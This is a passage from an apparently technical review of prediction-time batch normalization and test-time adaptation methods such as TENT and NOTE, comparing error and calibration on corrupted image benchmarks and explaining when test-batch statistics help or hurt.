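With running statistics, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% on ImageNet-C. When Schneider and colleagues computed the statistics from all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity, the mCE fell to 62.2% and average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Nado and colleagues, who used batches of 100 in their main ImageNet-C experiment, reached an mCE of 60.28%. To their knowledge, this was the best result at the time for a model without extra data augmentation or changes to training. They trained their own ResNet-50, so the two-point difference between the papers may not come from the normalization.

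The gain extends beyond ResNet-50. Schneider and colleagues tested 25 pretrained torchvision architectures with batches of 2,000 images, and mCE fell for all of them, typically by about 10 points.

They also tested networks already trained for robustness. Some had trained on stylized images, which keep the shapes but change the textures, some on noise chosen to fool the network, and others with the data augmentation methods AugMix and DeepAugment. The table gives each network's mCE when batch normalization uses the running statistics from training, those statistics mixed with statistics from a batch of eight test images, and statistics from at least 4,096 test images.

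| Network and training | Running statistics | Eight images, mixed | Large test batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.7% | 65.0% | 62.2% |
| ResNet-50, stylized images | 69.3% | 61.5% | 59.5% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial noise | 63.4% | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3% | 55.4% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6% | 48.4% | 45.4% |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5% | 40.7% | 38.0% |

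With new batch-norm statistics, the standard network did slightly better than networks trained with AugMix or adversarial noise that kept their original statistics. The new statistics also improved the networks trained with those methods. The mCE fell by fewer points for the most robust networks, which had fewer errors left to remove, but the reduction was between 14% and 22% of the original mCE in every row.

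Batch normalization itself might make networks fragile, in which case new statistics would only repair a problem it created. To test this, Schneider and colleagues trained residual networks without batch normalization. Some used Fixup's starting weights, and others used Group Normalization, which computes its statistics within each image over groups of channels. The table gives these networks' mCE on ImageNet-C.

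| Layers | Fixup | Group Normalization | Batch normalization, running statistics | Batch normalization, test statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.0% | 72.4% | 76.7% | 62.2% |
| 101 | 68.2% | 67.6% | 69.0% | 59.1% |
| 152 | 67.6% | 65.4% | 69.3% | 58.0% |

The objection is partly right, since batch normalization with running statistics was the worst choice at every depth. But switching to test statistics did more than correct that weakness, because it put batch normalization 7 to 10 points ahead of the better alternative. Nado and colleagues made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10-C, retuning the training settings for each type of normalization, and also found prediction-time batch normalization the most effective overall.

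These gains shrink or disappear for networks pretrained on enormous image collections and for batches that mix many corruptions.

### Calibration as corruption grows

Schneider and colleagues reported error rates, while Nado and colleagues also measured the Brier score and ECE. Nado and colleagues used a 20-layer residual network with batches of 500 on CIFAR-10-C and the 50-layer network with batches of 100 on ImageNet-C. Their 95 test sets covered 19 corruptions at five severities, and for each severity they plotted the median, quartiles and extremes across the corruptions.

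With running statistics, the Brier score got worse as corruption severity increased. Test-batch statistics gave consistently lower (better) scores. On clean ImageNet images, test-batch statistics slightly worsened accuracy and the Brier score but improved ECE.

Nado and colleagues also combined the method with temperature scaling and with deep ensembles of ten networks, in which each network normalized with the test batch. On CIFAR-10-C, corruption severity hardly affected the ensemble's Brier score. On ImageNet-C, the ensemble had the best accuracy and Brier score of all the methods tested, but its ECE was worse than that of an ensemble using running statistics.

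Nado and colleagues attribute the ensemble's worse ECE to using 30 confidence bins, because the Brier score still improved. That reasoning is weak, because accuracy also improved, and higher accuracy can improve the Brier score even if calibration gets worse. Underconfidence is another possible cause. Suppose one network gives cat 70% and dog 30%, and another gives cat 40% and dog 60%. Their average confidence is 65%, but the averaged prediction gives cat only 55%. Averaging can never raise confidence above the members' average, and it usually raises accuracy. This corrects overconfident networks, but if test-batch statistics have already removed most of the overconfidence, averaging can make the ensemble underconfident.

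Burns and Steinhardt give numerical results for single networks, a 40-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. They computed the batch normalization statistics separately for each corruption and severity, using all the images in that set.

| | Accuracy, running | Accuracy, test | ECE, running | ECE, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3% | 83.6% | 21.5% | 11.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% | 12.0% | 5.2% |

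The ECE on CIFAR-10-C roughly halved because the network gave more right answers at about the same confidence, assuming it was overconfident in every bin. Under that assumption, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence was 72.3 + 21.5 = 93.8% with running statistics and 83.6 + 11.3 = 94.9% with test statistics. On ImageNet-C, accuracy rose by 8.8 points and ECE fell by 6.8, so extra right answers could again explain the whole improvement. In Nado and colleagues' ImageNet-C experiment, by contrast, confidence also fell slightly.

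A lower ECE is useful whatever its cause, but when accuracy also improves, the lower ECE is not evidence that the network has become better at lowering its confidence on difficult images.

### TENT

The best-known extension of prediction-time batch normalization also learns from the test images. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, start from the observation that predictions with low entropy tend to be right more often. Their method, TENT (for "test entropy"), therefore changes the network to lower the entropy of its predictions:

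1. Normalize a test batch with its own statistics and predict the classes.
2. Compute the average entropy of these predictions.
3. Move the scale $\gamma_c$ and shift $\beta_c$ of every channel a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy.
4. Use the new scales and shifts for the next batch.

The method needs no labels, and the scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Unlike prediction-time batch normalization, it needs a backward pass to compute the gradients.

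Wang and colleagues compared the two methods at the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, using a 26-layer residual network and batches of 128. For ImageNet-C they used ResNet-50, batches of 64 and all five severities. The table gives the error rates.

| | Running statistics | Test-batch statistics | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
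| ImageNet-C | not given | 49.9% | 44.0% |

The new batch normalization statistics alone account for 89% of TENT's improvement on CIFAR-10-C and 82% on CIFAR-100-C. Papers that compare TENT only with an unmodified network therefore overstate the benefit of the entropy updates.

Entropy can also fall without any improvement in the answers. Suppose an update multiplies all the logits $z_k$ of an image by a common factor $s$. The entropy of its prediction then changes at the rate

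$$\frac{dH}{ds}=-s\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z)$$

where the variance weights each logit by its predicted probability. A variance is never negative, so larger logits always lower the entropy unless all the logits are equal. The true label does not appear in the formula, which means that wrong answers gain confidence along with right ones.

For example, a classifier that makes 100 two-class predictions at 70% confidence and gets 70 right is perfectly calibrated on those images. Multiplying the logits by 1.5 lowers the entropy from 0.61 to 0.53 and raises the confidence to 78%, but 70 answers are still right, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.08. This is equivalent to temperature scaling with $T=0.67$, whereas an overconfident network needs a $T$ above 1.

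Wang and colleagues recognize that the objective has a trivial solution for a single image: assign all the probability to the most likely class. To prevent this, they optimize over whole batches and adjust only parameters that all images share. TENT therefore can't sharpen each prediction separately, but it can still sharpen all of them at once by increasing the scales in the last normalization layers. Whether this worsens calibration depends on whether accuracy rises as fast as confidence.

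### Gains and losses by corruption

*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) separates the effects of the statistics and the updates. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested a standard 28-layer Wide ResNet on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with batches of 200 and a fresh copy of the network for each combination. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 15 corruptions.

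| Severity | Running statistics | Test-batch statistics | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Over all 75 combinations, test-batch statistics raised accuracy by 12.2 points and TENT raised it by 13.3. TENT is probably slightly more accurate for this network and procedure, because it was ahead at every severity. Guha Majumdar and Saha warn that the ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, but much of the intervals' width comes from differences between corruptions, which affect both methods alike.

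The gain from test-batch statistics varied far more between corruptions than between methods. It averaged 25.9 points for noise, 14.4 for blur, 7.3 for digital corruptions and 4.6 for weather. On the hardest test set, impulse noise at severity 5, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 63.7%, and TENT raised it to 67.0%.

Test-batch statistics reduced accuracy in seven of the 75 combinations: brightness at severities 1 to 3, fog at severities 1 and 2, and contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. In these cases the unmodified network already classified at least 90% of the images correctly, so there was little shift to correct. The losses were small; for brightness at severity 1, test-batch statistics lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and TENT by 1.1. TENT reduced accuracy in six combinations.

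The study also included EATA, a variant of TENT that doesn't learn from images whose predictions are uncertain or resemble earlier ones. Its accuracy differed from that of test-batch statistics alone by an average of only 0.09 points. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this small difference to strict filtering.

EATA's similarity threshold probably explains this result. The filter rejects an image if its predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with the running average of earlier predictions. With ten equally common classes, that average is close to 10% for each class, so any prediction has a similarity of at least $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$. The filter would therefore reject nearly every image after the first batch, which makes the EATA result closer to a second measurement of prediction-time batch normalization than to a test of selective updates.

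Guha Majumdar and Saha did not record the confidence of the predictions. Their study is good evidence of where new statistics improve accuracy, but not of whether confidence was suitable for the additional correct predictions or the remaining wrong ones.

### The strongest recent results

The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* compares error rates at severity 5 when corruptions follow one another and the network is never reset. The networks are a 28-layer Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10-C, a 29-layer ResNeXt for CIFAR-100-C and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C.

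| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running statistics | 43.5% | 46.5% | 82.0% |
| Test-batch statistics | 20.4% | 35.8% | 65.2% |
| TENT | 20.7% | 34.2% | 62.5% |
| Robust Mean Teacher | 13.9% | 29.4% | 54.8% |

Robust Mean Teacher keeps a second, slowly changing copy of the network and uses its predictions to guide the updates, which roughly doubles the memory needed. Its ImageNet-C result is the best in the survey. On CIFAR-10-C, a Vision Transformer that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of the test images reached a lower error of 12.6%.

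*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports an error of 39.2% on ImageNet-C, but its network's error was only 55.8% before adaptation, compared with 82.0% for the ResNet-50 in the survey. Even so, prediction-time batch normalization is no longer among the most accurate methods. On CIFAR-10-C, however, it still reduces error by 23 percentage points, compared with 30 for Robust Mean Teacher.

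TENT's small advantage depends on resetting the network for each corruption. Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiment did this, and TENT's error at severity 5 was 18.6%. In the survey, where updates carry over from one corruption to the next, its error was 20.7%, slightly worse than with test-batch statistics alone. Over ten rounds of the corruptions, its error can exceed 50% because each update builds on the mistakes of earlier ones.

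Guha Majumdar and Saha found no such collapse in a continuous run, but it lasted only 256 batches. One round of all 15 corruptions takes 750 batches of 200 images. Prediction-time batch normalization cannot accumulate errors in this way because it discards its statistics after each batch.

### Calibration after parameter updates

*Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (Han, Yang and Kim, 2025) gives the clearest recent comparison of calibration with and without updates. It proposes CRETTA, which trains the network to distinguish test images from stored training images rather than to lower entropy. The paper's mCE divides each network's error by the unmodified network's error, rather than by AlexNet's, so 100% means no change. The table gives mCE and ECE (10 bins) at severity 5.

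| Method | CIFAR-10-C, relative error | CIFAR-10-C, ECE | CIFAR-100-C, relative error | CIFAR-100-C, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running statistics | 100.0% | 10.2% | 100.0% | 17.7% |
| Test-batch statistics | 87.4% | 4.9% | 86.6% | 8.3% |
| Pseudo-labels | 84.9% | 10.1% | 93.3% | 23.8% |
| TENT | 73.9% | 5.5% | 78.9% | 8.9% |
| CRETTA | 71.3% | 4.2% | 78.4% | 8.0% |

Using test-batch statistics alone halved the ECE on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Adding TENT removed many more errors but made the ECE slightly worse. Training on pseudo-labels, which treats the network's own confident answers as correct, erased the whole calibration gain on CIFAR-10-C and left the CIFAR-100 network worse calibrated than with no adaptation. CRETTA reduced both the errors and the ECE, though its ECE was only slightly better than with test-batch statistics alone. On TinyImageNet-C, a smaller relative of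 ImageNet-C, no method lowered the ECE much. It was 16.2% with running statistics, 13.7% with test-batch statistics and 13.5% with CRETTA.

In this experiment, test-batch statistics seem to have lowered the network's confidence as well as raising its accuracy. CRETTA's error on CIFAR-10-C was 11.7%, which implies an error of roughly 16% for the unmodified network and 14% with test-batch statistics. Accuracy rose by only a few points, less than the 5.3-point fall in ECE, so if the unmodified network was overconfident throughout, average confidence must have fallen too. This differs from the pattern in Burns and Steinhardt's figures, perhaps because this network was already much more robust than the standard Wide ResNet, which has an error of 43.5% at the same severity.

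Averaged over all severities of CIFAR-10-C, prediction-time batch normalization lowered the ECE from 5.5% to 3.2%, but the relative error rose to 101.5%. The total number of mistakes may not have risen, because averaging ratios gives great weight to easy corruptions. For example, if the error rises from 5% to 7% under one corruption and falls from 40% to 30% under another, the average ratio is 107.5%, but the average error drops from 22.5% to 18.5%.

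On ImageNet-C, *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* shows that greater accuracy does not always bring better uncertainty estimates. All four update methods it tested made fewer mistakes than the unmodified network but were worse calibrated. TENT lowered the error from 55.8% to 51.0% but raised the ECE from 5.3% to 12.6%. ViDA had the second-lowest error, 43.4%, and the highest ECE, 14.6%. The paper's own method had the lowest error and an ECE of 8.7%, still above the unmodified network's 5.3%.

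*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) describes methods that adapt without labels as commonly overconfident. For ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, EATA's selection of reliable images lowered the ECE only from TENT's 11.7% to 10.5%.

Overconfidence can also build up during a run. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, applied TENT to CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise and found that the calibration error tripled from start to finish. The corruption stayed the same throughout, so TENT's updates caused the increase.

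Style Invariance as a Correctness Likelihood (SICL) keeps the updates but replaces the confidence. It randomly changes the mean and standard deviation of each channel in an image's first-layer activations, which mostly affects style, such as colour and contrast. It repeats this 20 times and uses the share of unchanged answers as the initial confidence, so if 15 of the 20 variants still give "cat", that confidence is 75%. SICL then lowers this value if the answer also stays the same when the image's content is distorted, because such an answer probably does not depend on what the image shows.

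SICL and MCBN both estimate uncertainty by varying means and standard deviations. SICL perturbs the image's own statistics in one layer, while MCBN replaces the normalization statistics in every layer.

Nam and colleagues compared SICL with four other ways to correct a model's confidence. Two of them, TransCal and PseudoCal, are forms of temperature scaling designed for shifted data. The table gives the ECE of a ResNet-50 updated by TENT, averaged over the 15 corruptions at severity 5.

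| Correction | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 22.7% | 9.6% | 23.9% |
| MC dropout | 16.3% | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| TransCal | 56.7% | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| PseudoCal | 9.4% | 7.4% | 14.1% |
| SICL | 6.4% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

Ordinary temperature scaling did especially badly on CIFAR-10-C, with an ECE of 22.7%. The network was wrong on 22.9% of the images, so an ECE that high means its average confidence was close to 100%. The temperature was fitted on clean images before TENT updated the network.

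SICL had the lowest ECE in 63 of the 72 settings Nam and colleagues tested, which covered five update methods, three architectures, and both fixed and changing corruptions. They did not apply it to prediction-time batch normalization without updates. That combination would avoid the overconfidence that entropy updates cause, but it would lose the advantage of a single pass because the model would also have to process the 20 variants.

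## When the test batch gives the wrong statistics

Prediction-time batch normalization works when a test batch's mean and variance differ from the training statistics mainly because of the distribution shift. The batch must therefore be large, its images must share one kind of shift, and its classes must appear in roughly the same proportions as in training. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) lists large batches and a controlled class mix among the method's requirements, and adds that even then the new statistics are not guaranteed to correct the shift.

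The benchmark experiments described so far mostly met these conditions. Researchers processed each corruption separately, usually in batches of 64 or more, and CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C have equal numbers of images per class. In a live system, images may arrive in small groups, from several cameras, or with one class far more common than the rest. Statistics computed from such batches can make a network less accurate than the running statistics from training would, sometimes without making it much less confident.

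### Small batches

In a fully connected layer, normalizing a batch of two images gives values of +1 and −1 whether the two activations were close together or far apart, so the output shows the next layer only which activation was higher. Convolutional layers preserve more information. With a single image, the method becomes instance normalization.

On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% with the running statistics from training. When Schneider and colleagues used only test-batch statistics, they needed about eight images per batch to beat that. The table shows the mCE when the training statistics count as one extra image ($N=1$ in their mixing rule) and when $N$ has its best value for each batch size.

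| Images per batch | mCE, N = 1 | mCE, best N | Weight of the test batch at the best N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8% | 71.4% | 6% |
| 4 | 81.1% | 67.5% | 20% |
| 8 | 71.6% | 65.0% | 20% |
| 16 | 66.8% | 63.3% | 33% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 62.2% | 33% |
| 64 | 63.3% | 61.7% | 33% |

With one image and $N=1$, ResNet-50 made more mistakes than AlexNet. A good mixture of running and test-batch statistics improved on running statistics alone, even with one image. Networks trained for robustness can need larger batches to match the performance they get with running statistics. With eight images and $N=1$, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment had an mCE of 65.4%, compared with 60.4% using running statistics.

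The best weight for the test batch hardly changed between batch sizes of 16 and 64 images. *SPeaR* (2026), which mixes the statistics and also updates the network, similarly found that an equal blend of training and test statistics gave the lowest error on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C at every batch size tested from 4 to 256. The experiment tried only five weights, 25 percentage points apart, so it could have missed smaller changes in the best weight.

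Increasing the batch size brings diminishing returns, because quadrupling the batch only halves the sampling error. Nado and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 100 images on CIFAR-10-C, and performance on ImageNet-C levelled off between 100 and 250 images. With batches of more than 100 images, ECE on ImageNet-C rose slightly while accuracy and the Brier score kept improving. They suspect that the confidence bins caused this rise in ECE. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested batches of 32, 128 and 512 images on six corruptions and found that accuracy still rose with each increase.

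An average over a whole test set can hide how much results vary between small batches. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) tested each batch size ten times on microscope images of cells. With small batches, methods that used statistics from the test batch did worse on average, and their results varied widely from run to run. Methods with frozen statistics gave the same result at every batch size.

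A system that cannot wait for a large batch can collect statistics over time. Besides moving averages, the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes MemBN, which keeps the statistics of recent batches in a queue and combines them. Both methods rely on the earlier images having the same shift as the current ones.

### Several corruptions in one batch

In the earlier example, fog raised a channel's activations by 6. If only half of the batch is foggy, the batch mean is 3 and the variance is 1 + 9 = 10. An image with an activation of 2 in clear weather should normalize to 2 in either condition. In the mixed batch, it normalizes to −0.3 if the weather is clear and 1.6 if it is foggy. The batch statistics therefore move the foggy image closer to the correct value but move the clear image away from it. They also shrink the differences between images with the same weather to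 less than a third of their original size, which tends to produce smaller logits and lower confidence.

Two experiments on batches with mixed corruptions seem to disagree. Nado and colleagues classified images in batches of 500 drawn from a mix of 5 or 19 corruption types. Mixing worsened calibration on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, but calibration was still better than with running statistics. Schneider and colleagues shuffled together all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C, and the error of ResNet-50 fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. They concluded that the method no longer helped.

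The different measures probably account for much of the disagreement. A mixed batch can improve an overconfident network's calibration by shrinking its logits, even if accuracy doesn't improve. Schneider and colleagues reported only errors, so their experiment would not have detected this. The studies also used separately trained networks, and half of Nado and colleagues' evidence comes from CIFAR-10-C, where the new statistics generally help more.

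Mixing also reverses the ranking of normalization methods. On separate corruptions, batch normalization with test statistics had much lower error than Group Normalization and Fixup. On the shuffled images, those two had errors of 57.3% and 56.8%, about four points lower than batch normalization with either kind of statistics. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) and *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) similarly report that, on mixed corruptions, TENT was more stable with a ResNet-50 using Group Normalization, or with a Vision Transformer, than with a batch-normalized ResNet-50.

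Li Combeau and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when different kinds of images share one set of statistics. Their networks learned several kinds of images in turn, such as images from different cameras, and then adapted to unlabelled images of the next kind. The table gives accuracy averaged over six benchmarks for networks that kept no old training images.

| | Earlier kinds | New kind |
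|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.6% | 30.4% |
| Adapted to the new kind | 39.3% | 56.4% |
| Each kind in its own batches | 64.7% | 56.7% |
| DOSE | 58.6% | 55.1% |

Adapting to the new kind of image improved results on those images but worsened them on the others. Most of the harm disappeared when each test batch contained only one kind of image and was normalized with its own statistics, but a live system usually cannot sort its images this way.

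Their repair, DOSE, estimates the kind of each image instead. It records the typical channel means and variances of each kind in the input and in an early layer. For a new image, it computes the probability that the image belongs to the new kind and scales the adaptation by that probability. The system must first see each kind separately to record these values, a step that MixNorm, an older method, does not need. *MixNorm* (2021) reports that the method did much better than TENT on mixed corruptions and at small batch sizes, though TENT could do better with large batches of a single corruption.

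A shift can also differ between parts of the same image. Suppose the object in the middle produces activations with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and a black border sets the other 75% of positions to zero. The channel's mean is then 1 and its standard deviation is 1.8. An activation of 4 in the middle normalizes to 1.7 instead of the correct 0, and the differences between objects shrink by almost half. Burns and Steinhardt tested such borders on real images. Recomputing the statistics on the test batch lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet. Every image had the same border and the classes were balanced, so even a uniform batch can give harmful statistics when the shift affects only some positions.

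### Skewed classes

Suppose a channel separates two classes, averaging +1 for class A and −1 for class B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The trained network labels an image A if its normalized value is above 0 and B if it is below. In a balanced batch, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+0.25}=1.12$, so a typical image from class A normalizes to 0.89. In a batch of only class A images, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A typical image then normalizes to 0, on the decision boundary, and an image at 0.75 normalizes to −0.5, so the network labels it B.

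The table gives the accuracy for other mixes if both classes are Gaussian.

| Share of A in the batch | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 75% | 84.1% | 99.9% | 88.1% |
| 90% | 65.5% | 99.98% | 69.0% |
| 100% | 50.0% | none present | 50.0% |

Running statistics would give 97.7% accuracy for every class mix. With batch statistics, accuracy falls on the more common class because the batch mean and the decision boundary both move towards it and away from the rarer class.

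A skewed batch can make a network much less accurate but leave it almost as confident. If the network is perfectly calibrated on balanced batches, it gives the A image at 0.75 a 99% probability of being B when the batch contains only A images. Its average confidence over that batch is 94%, although only half of its answers are right. Confidence stays high because dividing by the smaller standard deviation of 0.5 spreads the activations out, which makes the logits larger.

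Burns and Steinhardt give a similar two-class example. They tested the effect by keeping only some classes of CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy fell as they removed classes and was below 50% when only one remained. In *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) used a 26-layer residual network and batches of 500 images from a single class. The table compares running statistics, test-batch statistics and their selective method.

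| Corruption severity | Running statistics | Test-batch statistics | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.0% | 19.9% | 87.0% |
| 1 | 89.2% | 19.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 78.5% | 18.0% | 73.4% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 17.0% | 63.0% |

With test-batch statistics, accuracy was below 20% even on clean images, so the class mix mattered far more than the corruption. This is below the 50% in the two-class example, probably because an image moved to the boundary can now be mistaken for any of nine wrong classes instead of one.

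Vianna and colleagues argue that the common class loses the most accuracy because of how activations are arranged in the late layers. Images of each class form a tight cluster there, and the cluster centres lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so subtracting one cluster's centre moves that class towards its decision boundary but barely affects the others. In early layers the classes overlap, so a skewed batch changes the mean less. Burns and Steinhardt's experiments support this account. Accuracy on a single class stayed high when they kept running statistics in the last 16 of 37 normalization layers, but keeping them in the first layers did not help.

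The selective method uses both observations:

1. Before deployment, pass the training images of each class through the network separately, and measure how far each channel's statistics move.
2. At prediction time, keep the running statistics in the channels that move most, and use test-batch statistics in the others. The share of channels with running statistics rises from 0% in the first normalization layer to 100% in the last.
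3. Classify the batch, estimate its class mix from the answers, and repeat step 2 with more weight on the classes that seem common.

On clean images from one class, the method reduced the loss from 75.1 points to 8.0. Choosing the channels at random in step 2 reduced it to 21.9 points, so most of the improvement comes from leaving the late layers unchanged. Without step 3, the loss was 14.1 points. The method took 0.89 seconds, compared with 0.39 for ordinary test-batch statistics, partly because of the second pass.

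A moderate skew can be harmless. Vianna and colleagues also trained a network to detect fatty liver in ultrasound images from one hospital and tested it on images from another institution. Fatty livers made up 84% of the training images and 69% of the test images. Most adaptation methods matched or beat running statistics on that test set, but became less reliable when the test batch contained only healthy or only fatty livers.

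*Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that a given mix of classes leads to similar confusions between classes under different corruptions. A correction learned for one corruption might therefore also work for others.

### Similar images in a row

Even if the classes are balanced over a whole day, individual batches may not be. A car's camera records mostly other cars on a motorway and more pedestrians in a city. In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) studied such streams with an 18-layer residual network and batches of 64, at the highest corruption severity. They ordered the CIFAR-10-C images so that members of a class tended to arrive together, and sorted ImageNet-C by class. The table gives the error rates.

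| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, ordered | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running statistics | 42.3% | 42.3% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Test-batch statistics | 21.6% | 73.4% | 76.0% | 96.9% |
| Moving average | 21.7% | 63.6% | 75.9% | 89.0% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 70.3% | 80.6% |

The same network's error on the same images was 21.6% or 73.4%, depending only on the order of the images. On real driving footage with artificial rain, test-batch statistics also raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4%. Larger batches helped because they covered more of the stream, but they also delayed predictions.

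A moving average helps if it covers enough classes. On an ordered CIFAR-100-C stream, it reduced the error from 65.0% to 49.6%, a much larger gain than on CIFAR-10-C. This is probably because runs of similar images are shorter in CIFAR-100, which has 100 test images per class instead of CIFAR-10's 1,000.

LAME adjusts only the output probabilities and leaves the network's statistics and weights unchanged. Its error was lower than with running statistics when the stream was ordered, but slightly higher when the stream was shuffled. Its benefit therefore depends on knowing something about the order of the images.

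NOTE combines two repairs. The first, instance-aware batch normalization, compares each image's own channel mean $\tilde\mu$ with the stored mean $\bar\mu$ and ignores differences that could be due to chance. For a channel with standard deviation $\bar\sigma$ and $L$ positions, the mean used for normalization is

$$\mu=\bar\mu+\psi\!\left(\tilde\mu-\bar\mu;\;\frac{4\bar\sigma}{\sqrt{L}}\right)$$

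The function $\psi(d;\lambda)$ returns 0 if $d$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and otherwise moves $d$ towards zero by $\lambda$. With a stored mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and an 8 × 8 grid, the threshold $\lambda$ is 0.5. The layer then uses the stored mean for an image with a mean of 0.4, and uses 1.5 for an image with a mean of 2. The variance follows the same rule. Because the other images in the batch don't affect the calculation, this repair alone gave the same error, 24.6%, on the shuffled and ordered CIFAR-10-C streams.

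The second repair keeps a memory of 64 images, balanced across the classes the network predicts, and uses it to update the stored statistics and the learned scales and shifts. Together, the two repairs nearly removed the effect of image order on CIFAR-10-C, but sorting the images still raised the error on ImageNet-C by about ten points.

The main practical drawback of NOTE is that Gong and colleagues trained their networks with the new normalization layers, so it is not a simple change to an existing network. They used a threshold multiplier of 4 throughout and found that results were not very sensitive to this choice, but *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) describes the layers as highly sensitive to it.

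None of this helps a moving average if one class remains more common throughout the stream. *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) found that RoTTA, a moving-average method, performed much worse under such a lasting imbalance. The paper's fix keeps separate statistics for each predicted class and combines them into balanced overall statistics. In the two-class example, averaging the class means of +1 and −1 gives 0 whatever the class mix. The fix relies on most predicted classes being right, which is less likely under a severe shift.

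More generally, a hostile image in the batch can change the predictions for all the others.

### Natural shifts

Algorithmic corruptions change every image in a similar way, but newly collected photographs may differ from the training images in many unrelated ways. ImageNet-V2 is a test set for ImageNet, collected to resemble the original as closely as possible. Nado and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on the version that matches the original test set in selection frequency, a measure of how readily people recognized the class in an image.

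| | Accuracy, running | Accuracy, test batch | ECE, running | ECE, test batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 62.02% | 58.32% | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| With temperature scaling | 62.02% | 58.32% | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| Ensemble of ten | 65.50% | 62.08% | 0.020 | 0.026 |

The single network became less accurate but better calibrated. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell 5.7 points, from 70.5% to 64.8%, while its accuracy fell 3.7 points. This is clearer evidence than many of the CIFAR-10-C results that the method can lower confidence, because higher accuracy could explain the better ECE in those results. But the network's predictions got worse overall, with the Brier score rising from 0.51 to 0.55. The ensemble became less accurate and less well calibrated, perhaps because averaging had already removed most of its overconfidence.

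Nado and colleagues expected the accuracy loss because running statistics still describe these images well. Noise from small batches cannot be the whole reason, because Burns and Steinhardt computed the statistics from all available test images and still saw accuracy fall from 63.2% to 60.9% on ImageNet-V2 and from 76.1% to 75.6% on the original test set. They traced the loss to data augmentation. Networks train on randomly cropped and flipped images, so their running statistics describe those images rather than the unaltered test images. Computing the new statistics on test images with the same augmentation prevented the loss.

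ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Test-batch statistics raised the accuracy of DenseNet-121 only from 1.80% to 1.87%, but lowered its ECE from 0.41 to 0.29. Its average confidence therefore fell from about 43% to 31%, which is still far above its accuracy. Schneider and colleagues found that the error of ResNet-50 stayed above 99%.

The results were better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50's error fell from 63.8% to 59.9%, slightly below the 61.2% of a network with Group Normalization. All eight networks that Schneider and colleagues tested on ImageNet-R improved, by 1.8 to 5.3 percentage points. ResNet-50 needed more than 32 images per batch to benefit, compared with about eight on ImageNet-C.

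On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects from unusual viewpoints and against new backgrounds, the error fell only from 78.2% to 76.0%. The error was 70.8% with Group Normalization and 71.5% with Fixup. Schneider and colleagues attribute the small gain to the lack of a systematic shift across the images. A chair lying on its side and a pan photographed from below do not shift a channel's mean in the same direction, so a new mean cannot correct both.

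### Networks pre-trained on very large collections
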